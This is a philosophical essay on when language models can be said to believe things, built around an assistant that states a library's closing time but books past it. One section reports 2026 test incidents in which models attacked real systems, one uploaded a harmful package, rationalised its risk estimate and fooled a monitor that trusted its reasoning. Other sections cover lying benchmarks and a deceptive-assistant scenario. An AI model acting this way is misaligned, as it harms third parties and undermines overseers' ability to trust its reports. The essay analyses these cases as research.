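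Early tests avoided this problem by giving the model a simple task. Researchers asked a model whether "Paris is in France" is true or false, altered the activations that seemed to mark truth, and checked whether its answers got worse. If they did, this shows that the model uses those activations when it says what is true. The library assistant might pass such a test, since it made mistakes only when it made a booking.

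### Harding's criterion for representations of grammar

Harding states a close predecessor of this use requirement in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which examines what it takes for a pattern of activations to represent a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. On her account, the activations that a model produces while performing a task represent a property only if they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

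To test for use, researchers need to remove the information about Z and leave everything else in place. They cannot directly observe how later parts of the model read the activations, so Harding proposes training several probes as stand-ins for those parts. The intervention must make the predictions of every successful probe for Z less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

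She measures a probe's uncertainty by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability the probe gives to each. A probe that gives "singular" 99% and "plural" 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. If the intervention moves both probabilities to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two answers.

The model's output must then get worse "in an expected way". In one of Harding's examples, a model chooses the verb after "the man with the children", and it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it gives each 50% after the intervention, it was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If it gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse for the task, but it is still treating the subject as singular. In the umbrella example, the newspaper is a change of the expected kind, but an apple would not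 be.

Harding requires the possibility of error because she wants to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. For example, if a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that representation should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Measuring only the information a representation carries would not identify the mistake. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about people with the example of someone who puts on distorting prisms and reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, but she is wrong about where it is. Herrmann and Levinstein see no need for a separate requirement, since anything that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true.

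Harding's criterion applies to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about what a model represents less general, and so less useful for explaining what it does. The objection matters more for belief than for grammar, because a belief should be available for any task it bears on. If the library assistant uses the closing time to answer questions but not to make bookings, then on Harding's criterion it represents the closing time relative to the first task but not the second. This describes the mismatch exactly, but it does not settle whether the assistant believes that the library closes at five. Harding's subject is what parts of a model represent, and she leaves aside what the whole system believes.

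### Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*

Anyone could check Schwitzgebel's conditions without examining the model's internals. They are conditions for belief*, so nobody has to decide first whether the model is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "narrow dispositionalism" for the view that dispositions of this sort are enough for belief itself, even without any conscious dispositions, and they count Stalnaker and Marcus among its defenders.

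There are five conditions, which concern stating P, inferring from it, not denying it and staying stable.

| Kind | What the model does | In the library example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating | It consistently gives P, or words to that effect, when someone asks directly | It answers "five" whenever a user asks about Fridays |
| Inferring | It frequently brings up P when P is relevant to something else it is writing | It mentions the closing time when a user plans to arrive at half past five |
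| Inferring | When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes Q or gets into a state that makes writing Q easier later | It works out that six is too late before it writes a booking |
| Not denying | It rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from P | It does not tell the user that the desk will be open at six |
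| Staying stable | It keeps these tendencies unless it meets new evidence against P | It does not switch to "seven" because a user sounds doubtful |

The assistant's first answer fits the condition on stating. Its booking goes against the second condition on inferring, since a command to a booking system is also text, and the assistant wrote it without taking into account that six was too late. But one lapse doesn't settle whether the assistant has the belief*, because the conditions use words such as "frequently" and "rarely" without giving numbers. Schwitzgebel considers this vagueness an advantage, because personality traits and human beliefs have fuzzy edges too. He also presents the conditions as sufficient for belief*, without claiming that a model must meet all of them.

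He tried the idea on two models from early 2025. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose unless he pressed it. It also sometimes reversed itself. On 11 March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, explaining that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element must be number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

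Schwitzgebel concluded that these models did not generally meet his conditions, and that it was probably wrong to say they had beliefs* about waffles or the positions of elements. He thought they did have beliefs* about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because their answers there were stable enough and well enough connected with other answers. The difficulty was telling where the beliefs* ended and "wobbly responding" began. He also noted that the situation was changing fast, and both models are now old, so his verdict should not be applied to their successors.

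The examples are somewhat ambiguous. Many people have no settled view about waffles and eggs, and would give different answers on different mornings. Few people have a ready belief about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. They would work it out from the order of the elements, as the model eventually did. The model's muddled reply may therefore show bad reasoning from beliefs* it did have, such as one about the atomic number of manganese.

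Schwitzgebel recommends a practical standard, on which saying that a model has a belief* "need only be good enough" for the purposes at hand. Whether the library assistant meets this standard depends on what the user relies on it for. Someone who only wants to know the opening hours can safely say that it knows when the library closes, but someone who lets it arrange her visits needs more than correct answers to justify saying so.

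### Where the inner test and the behavioural test disagree

Suppose an assistant meets all five of Schwitzgebel's conditions for having a belief* about a library's closing time. It reliably says "five", makes bookings for four o'clock, and warns users who plan to come later. Researchers find a pattern in its activations that marks "the library closes at five on Fridays" as true. They change the marking to false, and the assistant's behavior stays the same. They later discover that it relies on thousands of narrow rules, such as one for questions about Fridays and another for late-afternoon bookings, with no shared record of the closing time. The assistant has the belief* but fails the requirement of use.

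Real models may sometimes work a little like this. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein mention research suggesting that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of one-off rules rather than a few simple principles. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal. They say it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

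A deceptive assistant could meet the requirement of use even though it breaks Schwitzgebel's conditions on stating and on not denying. Suppose its goal is to make users arrive after the library closes. Its activations mark "the library closes at five" as true, and it uses this when it decides what to write. It tells everyone that the library closes at seven and books them in for six. When researchers change the activations to mark eight as the closing time instead of five, the assistant starts saying "ten".

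Schwitzgebel could reply that the second assistant has an excuse, much as a stingy host can believe that there is beer in the fridge and say that there is none. His five conditions are only sufficient, so they do not rule out a belief* here. But an observer can excuse the assistant's answers only if she knows its aim, and an outsider who sees only "seven" and "six o'clock" would probably conclude that it believes the library closes at seven. Examining the assistant's internals has an advantage in such a case, at least if researchers can interpret what they find.

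They cannot tell that from the activations alone. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method in which researchers list the functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and classify an inner state by the list it fits. The paper argues that such work also needs behavioural evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's own example supports this, because the only sign that the altered activations had worked as a belief was that the model recommended a newspaper.

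The approaches also differ on whether beliefs must persist. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this open, partly because researchers had hardly begun to measure how beliefs change during a conversation. Schwitzgebel makes stability one of the conditions for belief*. Suppose the library assistant's marking for "closes at five" switched from true to false just before it made the booking, with no new evidence. The representation might guide the assistant's output correctly at each moment, but the assistant would still lack the stable pattern that belief* requires.

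### Whether producing text is acting

All of this assumes that a belief can guide writing. A critic could object that a system that only produces text does not act, so a belief would have no actions to guide.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares two answers to the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob, a person, says "I think it's Burundi", and BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, gives the same answer. Shanahan argues that BOT does not really know this, because its model has learned which words are likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" rather than any fact about the world. It has learned in the same way that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle".

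Bob can also look at an atlas or ask a friend, and change his mind. Shanahan holds that something has beliefs about the world only if it can update them using evidence from the world. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system trained to predict text may come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict. This answers the comparison with the nursery rhyme, but not the requirement that the system be able to update its beliefs using evidence from the world.

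In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan 2024), Shanahan says that he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats. Some readers had taken him to be saying that a language model is only a text predictor and so could never have beliefs, a reading he rejects. He thinks the idea of belief is too closely tied to behaviour to suit a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.

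A chatbot does at least act, and Shanahan finds it natural to speak loosely of what it thinks. But it can't go and check whether a nearby pot is full of water. He regards the original use of the word "belief" as belonging to situations like that, in which a person finds something out and then adjusts what she says and does. Attributing beliefs requires less caution as developers add image input, then tools for fetching web pages or running code, and finally a robot body or an avatar in a virtual world.

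On this scale, the library assistant is well above a bare model. It can open the library's website, find that the Friday hours have changed and give a different answer. But Shanahan mainly considers whether a system responds to evidence, while the use criterion also covers what the system does next. An assistant could check the website every morning and correct its answer each time, but still book people in after closing time.

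Schwitzgebel describes a robot that would satisfy both demands. It assists a nurse and keeps a patient's pills in a certain drawer. While it is away, someone moves them. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to the old drawer, finds it empty, asks whether somebody has moved the pills, and starts to search or calls for help. It is natural to say that it went there because it thought the pills were still there. He observes that if belief required bodily action in a shared world, such a robot might have beliefs but a text-only model never could.

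Goldstein and Levinstein reject that restriction. People now do a great deal by typing, and someone who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They point to a 2024 study of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as proposer after playing responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as responder after playing proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that models can plan around other players. The evidence is fairly weak, since the earlier rounds were part of the text the models were continuing and could have changed their choices without any planning.

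Coding agents are a better example. An agent may break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests, and change its approach when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein say that an interpretationist would naturally explain this by the agent's beliefs about the code, its desire to meet the user's specification, and its intention to follow the current plan. But they leave the question open, for three reasons.

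An agent gets its goals from a user's prompt and does not form them itself. This may matter for whether it has desires of its own, but it makes testing for belief easier, because an explicit instruction gives the observer a good idea of the agent's goal. If a user has told the assistant to make sure that she gets her book, the six o'clock booking is stronger evidence that the assistant does not believe the library closes at five.

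Another is that many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they never build a lasting set of beliefs. That is a reason for attributing beliefs to an instance instead of the model. But the lack of memory does not explain the booking, because the assistant made it in the same session as its answer.

Their last reason is harder to dismiss. Pre-training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence an agent at once, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork. The six o'clock booking might then reflect a habit from training, such as a preference for times after work, that happened to outweigh the closing time.

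Goldstein and Levinstein think a related problem, instability, may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, they suggest that a model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but say different things to different people because it is not always honest. Inconsistent answers could therefore result from a model's aims rather than a lack of beliefs.

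In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein argued for looking inside models partly because there was little behaviour to observe. The spread of agents also weakens that argument, because an agent that edits files and makes bookings leaves a long record of choices. Researchers can also restart a model from exactly the same text as often as they like, which they cannot do with a person. They could run the Friday booking a hundred times, change the closing time on the website to seven in half of the runs, and see whether this changes the time the assistant chooses. Other researchers have since built statistical tests that compare models' statements with their decisions.

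In 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein still call behavioural evidence "much more limited" for language models than for people. They expect representationalists to settle more easily whether models have beliefs, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Their description of the behavioural evidence understates how much behaviour researchers can now observe in agents. But a longer record of actions does not by itself show what an agent was trying to do, so Herrmann and Levinstein's worry about unknown aims still applies.

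### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that P if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. People who refuse to say that a language model believes anything, however it behaves, can still use these terms to discuss its behaviour.

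Interpretationists define belief itself in this way, whereas Chalmers defines only a new term, "quasi-belief", and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful because it lets him say that Claude seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare without crediting it with beliefs like a human being's.

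The prefix "quasi-" sets aside every dispute about what real belief requires, including whether it requires an inner representation. Concluding that a model has "only" quasi-beliefs would misuse the term, because that conclusion needs a separate argument. Schwitzgebel's asterisk serves a similar purpose, but he added it because of doubts about consciousness.

Chalmers thinks that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to a particular thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the machine that runs it, and that this entity has the quasi-beliefs. Different answers about the closing time in two threads could therefore come from two quasi-agents with different quasi-beliefs. The library assistant gave its answer and made its booking in a single thread, so both belong to the same quasi-agent, and anyone who interprets its behaviour has to make sense of them together.

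## When a mismatch between statement and action counts as evidence

The library assistant said the library closes at five but booked six o'clock. The booking is evidence that the assistant lacks this belief only if an assistant without it would have been more likely to make that booking. Suppose an assistant that has the belief and wants the user to get her book would still pick a time after five once in twenty attempts, while one with no idea of the closing time would do so half the time. A booking after five is then ten times as likely if the belief is absent, so an observer who began with even odds should now put the odds at ten to one that the assistant lacks the belief.

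A mismatch between statement and action counts as evidence about the model's beliefs under four conditions. The model must have stated the same proposition that it needed when it acted, and it must have stated it sincerely. It must also have had an aim to which the fact mattered. Finally, the statement and the action must have come from the same believer.

### The same proposition

Suppose the assistant says that the town library closes at five on Fridays, and the user then asks it to book a Friday time to collect a map from the desk in the Harcourt Building. It books six o'clock. The Harcourt Building is the library, but the assistant doesn't know that, so it could reasonably book six while believing that the library closes at five.

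The German logician Gottlob Frege discussed this puzzle in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Someone who didn't know this could accept that Hesperus is a planet and deny that Phosphorus is, without making a logical error. Frege concluded that the two names present the planet in different ways, and that sentences containing them express different thoughts. On his view, the assistant stated one proposition and needed another, so there is no mismatch.

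Other philosophers hold that the two sentences express a single proposition, which a person can believe under one description and fail to recognise under another. A simple possible-worlds account leads to this view, since most philosophers now think there is no possible world in which Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets. The assistant would then be acting against a proposition it believes, but it would still be using its beliefs as well as anyone could. The booking doesn't count against the belief on either view.

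Words such as "I" and "today" cause a similar problem. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he didn't stop to fix his sack until he thought "I am making a mess". An assistant may likewise know the library's Friday hours and still book six o'clock today because its context window doesn't include the fact that today is Friday.

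An observer can check for a missing link of this kind by asking the assistant what the Harcourt Building is, or what day it is. Asking in a copy of the conversation is best, because the question might prompt the assistant to make a connection it had not made when it booked. The original example needs no such link, since the user mentioned Friday both times and meant the same library.

### A sincere statement

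Suppose the user is writing a play and asks the assistant to speak as a librarian in 1962. In that role, it says that the library closes at five on Fridays. Later it drops the role and books her a real appointment for six. The booking doesn't contradict anything the assistant asserted, because it never asserted that the real library closes at five. A similar mismatch can arise if the user says that the library closes at five and the assistant agrees only to please her. The assistant could also be lying. If it thinks that the library closes at seven and says "five" to discourage her from going, a six o'clock booking fits what it really believes.

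*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate lies from mistakes. It follows the traditional definition of lying, so it checks whether a model's statement matches its belief as well as whether the belief matches the facts. An assistant that correctly believes the answer is "five" but says "seven" is accurate but dishonest.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model under pressure by giving it a realistic task in which a false statement would be useful. Separately, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. They use another language model to identify the answer given in each reply. If the neutral answers agree with one another, the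 researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model lacks the knowledge, they record "no belief" and do not count a lie.

Ren and colleagues report that ten models from 2024 and early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. In a wider comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. The researchers relied on scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly deceive someone and left out obvious role-play, but they did not test separately for an intent to mislead.

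The method risks being circular because it judges a model's sincerity by its beliefs, which it infers from the model's own statements. The neutral answers reveal what a model believes only if they are sincere. If a model told the same lie under neutral questioning, the method would count it as honestly believing what it said. When asked whether it had lied in its earlier answers, GPT-4o gave replies that agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This gives the labels some support, but the replies are also statements, so relying on them assumes that they are sincere.

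The circle matters particularly for anyone applying the use criterion. Ren and colleagues say that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also use that belief when someone asks for directions to the capital. But their measure of belief covers only answers to questions. If the library assistant always said "five" when asked the closing time, it would count as believing that the library closes at five, no matter how it made its bookings.

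People deal with the same circularity in everyday life by considering motives. A stranger with nothing to gain from misleading people about the closing time is probably sincere, and MASK's neutral questions rely on similar reasoning. This reasoning is sensible for a question about the poverty rate, but riskier where training may have given a model a reason to say whatever people approve of.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, defined as one that accurately reports its beliefs, even if the feedback during training is always correct. An agent could instead learn to give the answer that its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are right, the two kinds of agent can give the same answers. For example, an assistant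 that reports its own belief about the closing time and an assistant that predicts what the user will find on the library's website both say "five" if the website is correct and both have read it. Their answers may differ if the page is outdated and they have learned the new hours elsewhere. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so most such training could still produce honest agents. It also does not apply to methods that examine a model's internals.

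Probes offer one way to avoid this circularity, since they don't depend on the model telling the truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to study models playing historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They tested false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that an "aether" carries light waves. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, it presented itself as the character 98% of the time, but the scores of the outdated claims rose by only 0.05. The model defended such a claim 14% of the time when a user challenged it, and reasoned from the claims in about a third of follow-up questions.

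The researchers compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. In an emergently misaligned Llama model, probe scores for claims denying or endorsing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Some training therefore seems to change more than what a model will say. However, the probes are imperfect evidence of belief. The outdated claims scored 0.43 after the character training, but only 0.05 of that came from the training, so the probes had already scored them as partly true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

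In the original library example, nobody asked the assistant to play a part or hinted at the answer they wanted, and it had no apparent reason to lie. So if it had a belief about the closing time at all, its answer was probably sincere.

### An aim to which the fact matters

Suppose the user is checking whether the booking page works. She asks the assistant to reserve any Friday slot and says she will cancel it straight away. The assistant may believe that the library closes at five and still book six o'clock, because a six o'clock slot tests the page as well as a four o'clock one. An observer who suspects this can make the time matter, for instance by adding that the user will lose the book unless she collects it on Friday, and then see whether the booking changes.

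Aims are harder to establish in long tasks, as several incidents in 2026 showed. On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information in a fictional network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In their written reasoning, models often called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic therefore thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

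In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment, which also disclosed a fourth incident. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements in judging what they believed. The attacks were consistent with the models' statements that everything was simulated. But a model that didn't care whether its targets were real would have attacked them too, so the attacks alone don't show that the models believed what they said.

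The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that uploaded a harmful software package to a public repository. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of the test and changed the evidence it saw. In runs restarted just before the model committed to the upload, signs that the system was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw, so its statements about the setting had almost no bearing on its actions.

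When Anthropic instead added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. The earlier result looks like indifference, but a completely indifferent model would have had no reason to stop.

The model may have needed near-certainty before it would stop. Let q be its credence that a target is real, h the badness of harming a real company, and b the value of completing the exercise. If it weighed these consistently, it would stop whenever q × h was greater than b. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. Continuing at that probability makes sense only if harming a real company is less than twenty times as bad as failing the exercise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its figure to "1 to 2% or less"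 without any new evidence, apparently to fit its decision to continue.

Anthropic also found that the model discounted evidence that the system was real. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly drew that conclusion about only 1%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the separate instances had to answer the question, while the original instance could ignore it and did so for 27% of the pieces. But the original instance described another 72% as part of the simulation, so inattention was not the main cause.

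People often talk themselves into a conclusion by discounting evidence, and then sincerely believe it. But there are signs that Mythos 5 was not entirely sincere. When researchers interrupted it to ask about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. Tools for interpreting its activations sometimes suggested "this is real" while it wrote the opposite in its reasoning, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

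A mixed explanation fits the Mythos 5 incident better than any single one. The model seems to have read the evidence in the way that let it continue and given too little weight to the remaining chance of harm. A plain belief that everything was simulated doesn't explain why strong signs that the situation was real changed what the model said but not what it did, and complete indifference doesn't explain why it obeyed the explicit notice. Anthropic similarly describes the model's conduct as a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness.

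The other models behaved differently. The actions of one, an internal research model, depended much more closely on what its reasoning said about the setting than those of Mythos 5 did. This model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and later broke off its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times without changes, the model backed off in 5.5% of runs. When researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the situation was real, it backed off every time, and when the sentence said the internet was simulated, it never did.

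Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company and attacked anyway, because it believed it had permission. When researchers asked, it usually claimed to have permission, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often it engaged with the company's system. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero. The model did not hold this belief very firmly, since it gave it up every time the researchers asked who had granted the permission. Without knowing about the belief, an observer who assumed that the model wanted to avoid harming real companies might conclude that it didn't believe what it had said about the company being real.

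Taking a model's statements at face value can also mislead a monitor, a program that looks for dangerous behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning referred to a simulation and the monitor concluded that the actions had no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

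### The same believer

One instance carried out the attack, and other instances recognised Anthropic's evidence as real. Whether this is a conflict within one believer depends on what the believer is. The library example raises the same question if the assistant reads the website and answers "five" on Monday, and the user asks for a booking in a new conversation on Wednesday. If the assistant can't see Monday's conversation and doesn't recheck the hours, it may have no information about them on Wednesday. The maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues has the same difficulty, because the researchers asked about the walls in a separate run.

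Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe four candidates that Chalmers considers. One is the model itself, meaning the function defined by its design and weights. Chalmers objects that this is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation as a believer should, and that it behaves too differently across conversations to have a coherent set of beliefs. Another candidate is the hardware that runs the model. But a service may process successive messages of one conversation in different cities, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

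The remaining two candidates are tied to a conversation. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of hardware. This is close to what Smolin and Wilder call an instance. A thread can include several virtual instances if each takes over the text of the conversation from the one before. The difference matters when a service switches to another model partway through. Chalmers prefers threads because the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

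Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because a model that takes over partway receives only the text. As a model writes, it stores activations from earlier words and uses them later. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activations representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, and the line ended with "rabbit". If another model took over halfway through the line, it would read the unfinished text, build its own activations and perhaps choose a different rhyme. In the library example, a replacement model would still see the word "five", but it would have to form its own state about the closing time.

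The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a model's processing to the next, so the character that seems to last through a conversation is an illusion. If he is right, nothing that could hold a belief persists from the answer to the booking. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored activations carry far more than the transcript does. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue against Birch and defend the idea that the simulated characters themselves could hold beliefs.

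The choice between a model and an instance matters in practice, as Smolin and Wilder found when they asked for probabilities after separate pieces of reasoning about the same case. They used 30 cases in each of three subjects and sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, without requiring the reasoning to settle on a number. The answers for each case form a tree, where those on the same branch share their reasoning text and those on different branches share only the case description.

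The figure of about half for the influence of the reasoning is an intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), where B is the variance between branches and W is the variance among answers on the same branch. It would be 0 if the reasoning made no difference and 1 if the reasoning completely fixed the answer. The typical value of about 0.5 is a share of the variation within each case, so it doesn't mean that the model's answers varied widely or that half of what it believes about kidney disease depends on chance.

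Smolin and Wilder also used reported probabilities to predict decisions, and vice versa. Evidence from a different branch improved the predictions, which suggests that instances of one model have much in common, but evidence from the same branch usually worked better, and sometimes much better. A researcher who asks for a probability in one run and observes a decision in another may therefore record a mismatch that is partly a difference between two instances. Smolin and Wilder had found that a single inferred belief predicts much of what strong models do, but the branching experiment used only Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, and neither is among the strongest models.

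Even one instance might contain more than one believer. Models can take on personas, which Beckmann and Butlin define as stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Examples include the usual helpful assistant and the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates for what counts as a mind. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation contains two minds if the persona changes. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, and is present in every conversation where that persona appears.

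In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to adopt a persona that claims to be conscious. They edited the activations stored from the model's earlier replies to make them more typical of the usual assistant, without changing the text. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards, it called itself a language model every time. The persona evidently depended on more than the words of the conversation, though Beckmann and Butlin regard the result as preliminary.

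Each candidate gives its own verdict on whether an answer and a later booking come from the same believer:

| Candidate | Separate conversations with the same model | A different model takes over mid-conversation | The persona changes mid-conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Different | Same |
| Virtual instance | Different | Different | Same |
| Thread | Different | Same | Same |
| Instance-persona | Different | Different | Different |
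| Model-persona | Same, if the persona is the same | Different | Different |

The model-persona view has the awkward consequence that a single mind can hold contradictory beliefs at once. It would do so if one user credibly told the assistant that the library now closes at five and another credibly told it seven. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. On that comparison, a mismatch between two conversations counts no more against attributing a belief than a change of mind does, so the view gives an observer little reason to compare the conversations.

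Playing a part doesn't necessarily create a new persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite Sturgeon and colleagues' results as evidence that a role such as Darwin is usually a shallow layer over the assistant, which fails the test of sincerity without adding another believer. A deeper change is harder to classify. Suppose a long conversation draws the library assistant into a hostile persona, which books six o'clock so that the user will find the doors locked. On the instance-persona view, this is a second mind that can read everything the first one wrote. On the virtual-instance view, it is the same mind with a new aim, and someone who accepts fragmentation might call the personas separate parts of that mind. The booking is no evidence against the belief about closing time on any of these readings, because anyone who wants the user to find the doors locked has to know when they close.

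## The view that a fact a model does not use is not believed

Suppose that the library assistant was not lying, that it wanted the user to get her book, and that a single instance gave the answer and made the booking. Suppose also that it behaves like this every time, so that the closing time never affects anything except its answers to direct questions. One verdict is that it doesn't believe the library closes at five. The argument for this verdict starts from the reasons people have for talking about beliefs at all:

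1. People attribute beliefs in order to explain and predict what someone does and infers.
2. A state that guides no inference or action beyond its own recital explains and predicts nothing except the recital.
3. So the recital alone is no ground for attributing a belief.

The assistant might have a belief that nobody has grounds to attribute to it, so a lack of grounds does not show that the belief is absent. To show that, we also need the premise that a state with no wider role is not a belief. Dispositionalists and most functionalists accept this premise. A representationalist might not, if the assistant had a representation that was available for planning but that it never happened to use.

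### Testing the premises

Schwitzgebel supports the first premise with an example about plaid dungarees. If you are choosing a birthday present for a friend, or your new boyfriend wears plaid dungarees, you want to know whether she finds them hideous. You care how her brain stores the opinion only insofar as it affects what she will do, feel and conclude.

But people also attribute beliefs to report what someone would say. In a 2017 draft of *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel calls this the testimonial role of belief attribution, and contrasts it with the role of predicting and explaining behaviour. One attribution usually serves both roles. A student who believes that class starts at two will say so if asked, and will turn up at two if she wants to attend. But if we say that the library assistant thinks the library closes at five, we correctly report what it would say and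 wrongly predict what it will book.

The first premise is therefore too strong, since we also attribute beliefs for reasons other than explaining conduct. But the testimonial role can't be enough by itself. A recorded telephone message also reliably gives the closing time, and nobody thinks the recording believes it. Something besides reliable speech must separate believers from recordings, and a good candidate is that beliefs explain a range of the believer's conduct.

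One objection to the second premise is that answering a question with a fact is a way of using it. To say "five", the assistant had to work out what the user was asking and select the closing time rather than the opening time. In the comments under his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2021), Schwitzgebel agrees that speech is an important kind of behaviour, but he doesn't think it is sufficient for belief.

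How much an answer shows about a model's beliefs depends on what else the model can do with the fact. A model is only reciting if it answers "five" to one wording of a question but fails when the user rephrases it. If a model can also tell a user that half past five is too late, it has drawn an inference, so the second premise doesn't apply to it. Modern models probably have very few facts that they can only recite in this narrow sense.

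The same test applies to what a model writes in its reasoning. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* groups conscious judgement with speech because a person can affirm something to herself when she is unwilling or unable to say it aloud. If the assistant writes "the library closes at five" in its reasoning and then makes a booking there for six o'clock, it still has not used the fact to plan.

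The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a belief's functional role as including its origin, its interactions with other mental states, and the actions it typically causes. The assistant's state may have the right origin, since reading the library's website produced it, but it has almost none of the rest of this role. We could still say that the assistant answers "five" because it believes the library closes at five, but this explains very little if the answer is the only sign of the belief.

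Merely stating a fact can be evidence that the speaker also uses it in other ways. People who say that a library closes at five usually plan around it, so hearing a librarian say it is a good reason to attribute the belief to her before seeing her act on it. The argument's conclusion therefore holds only when someone has looked for wider use and found none, or when the speaker is of a kind whose statements are a poor guide to its behavior.

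### Intellectualist and pragmatic accounts

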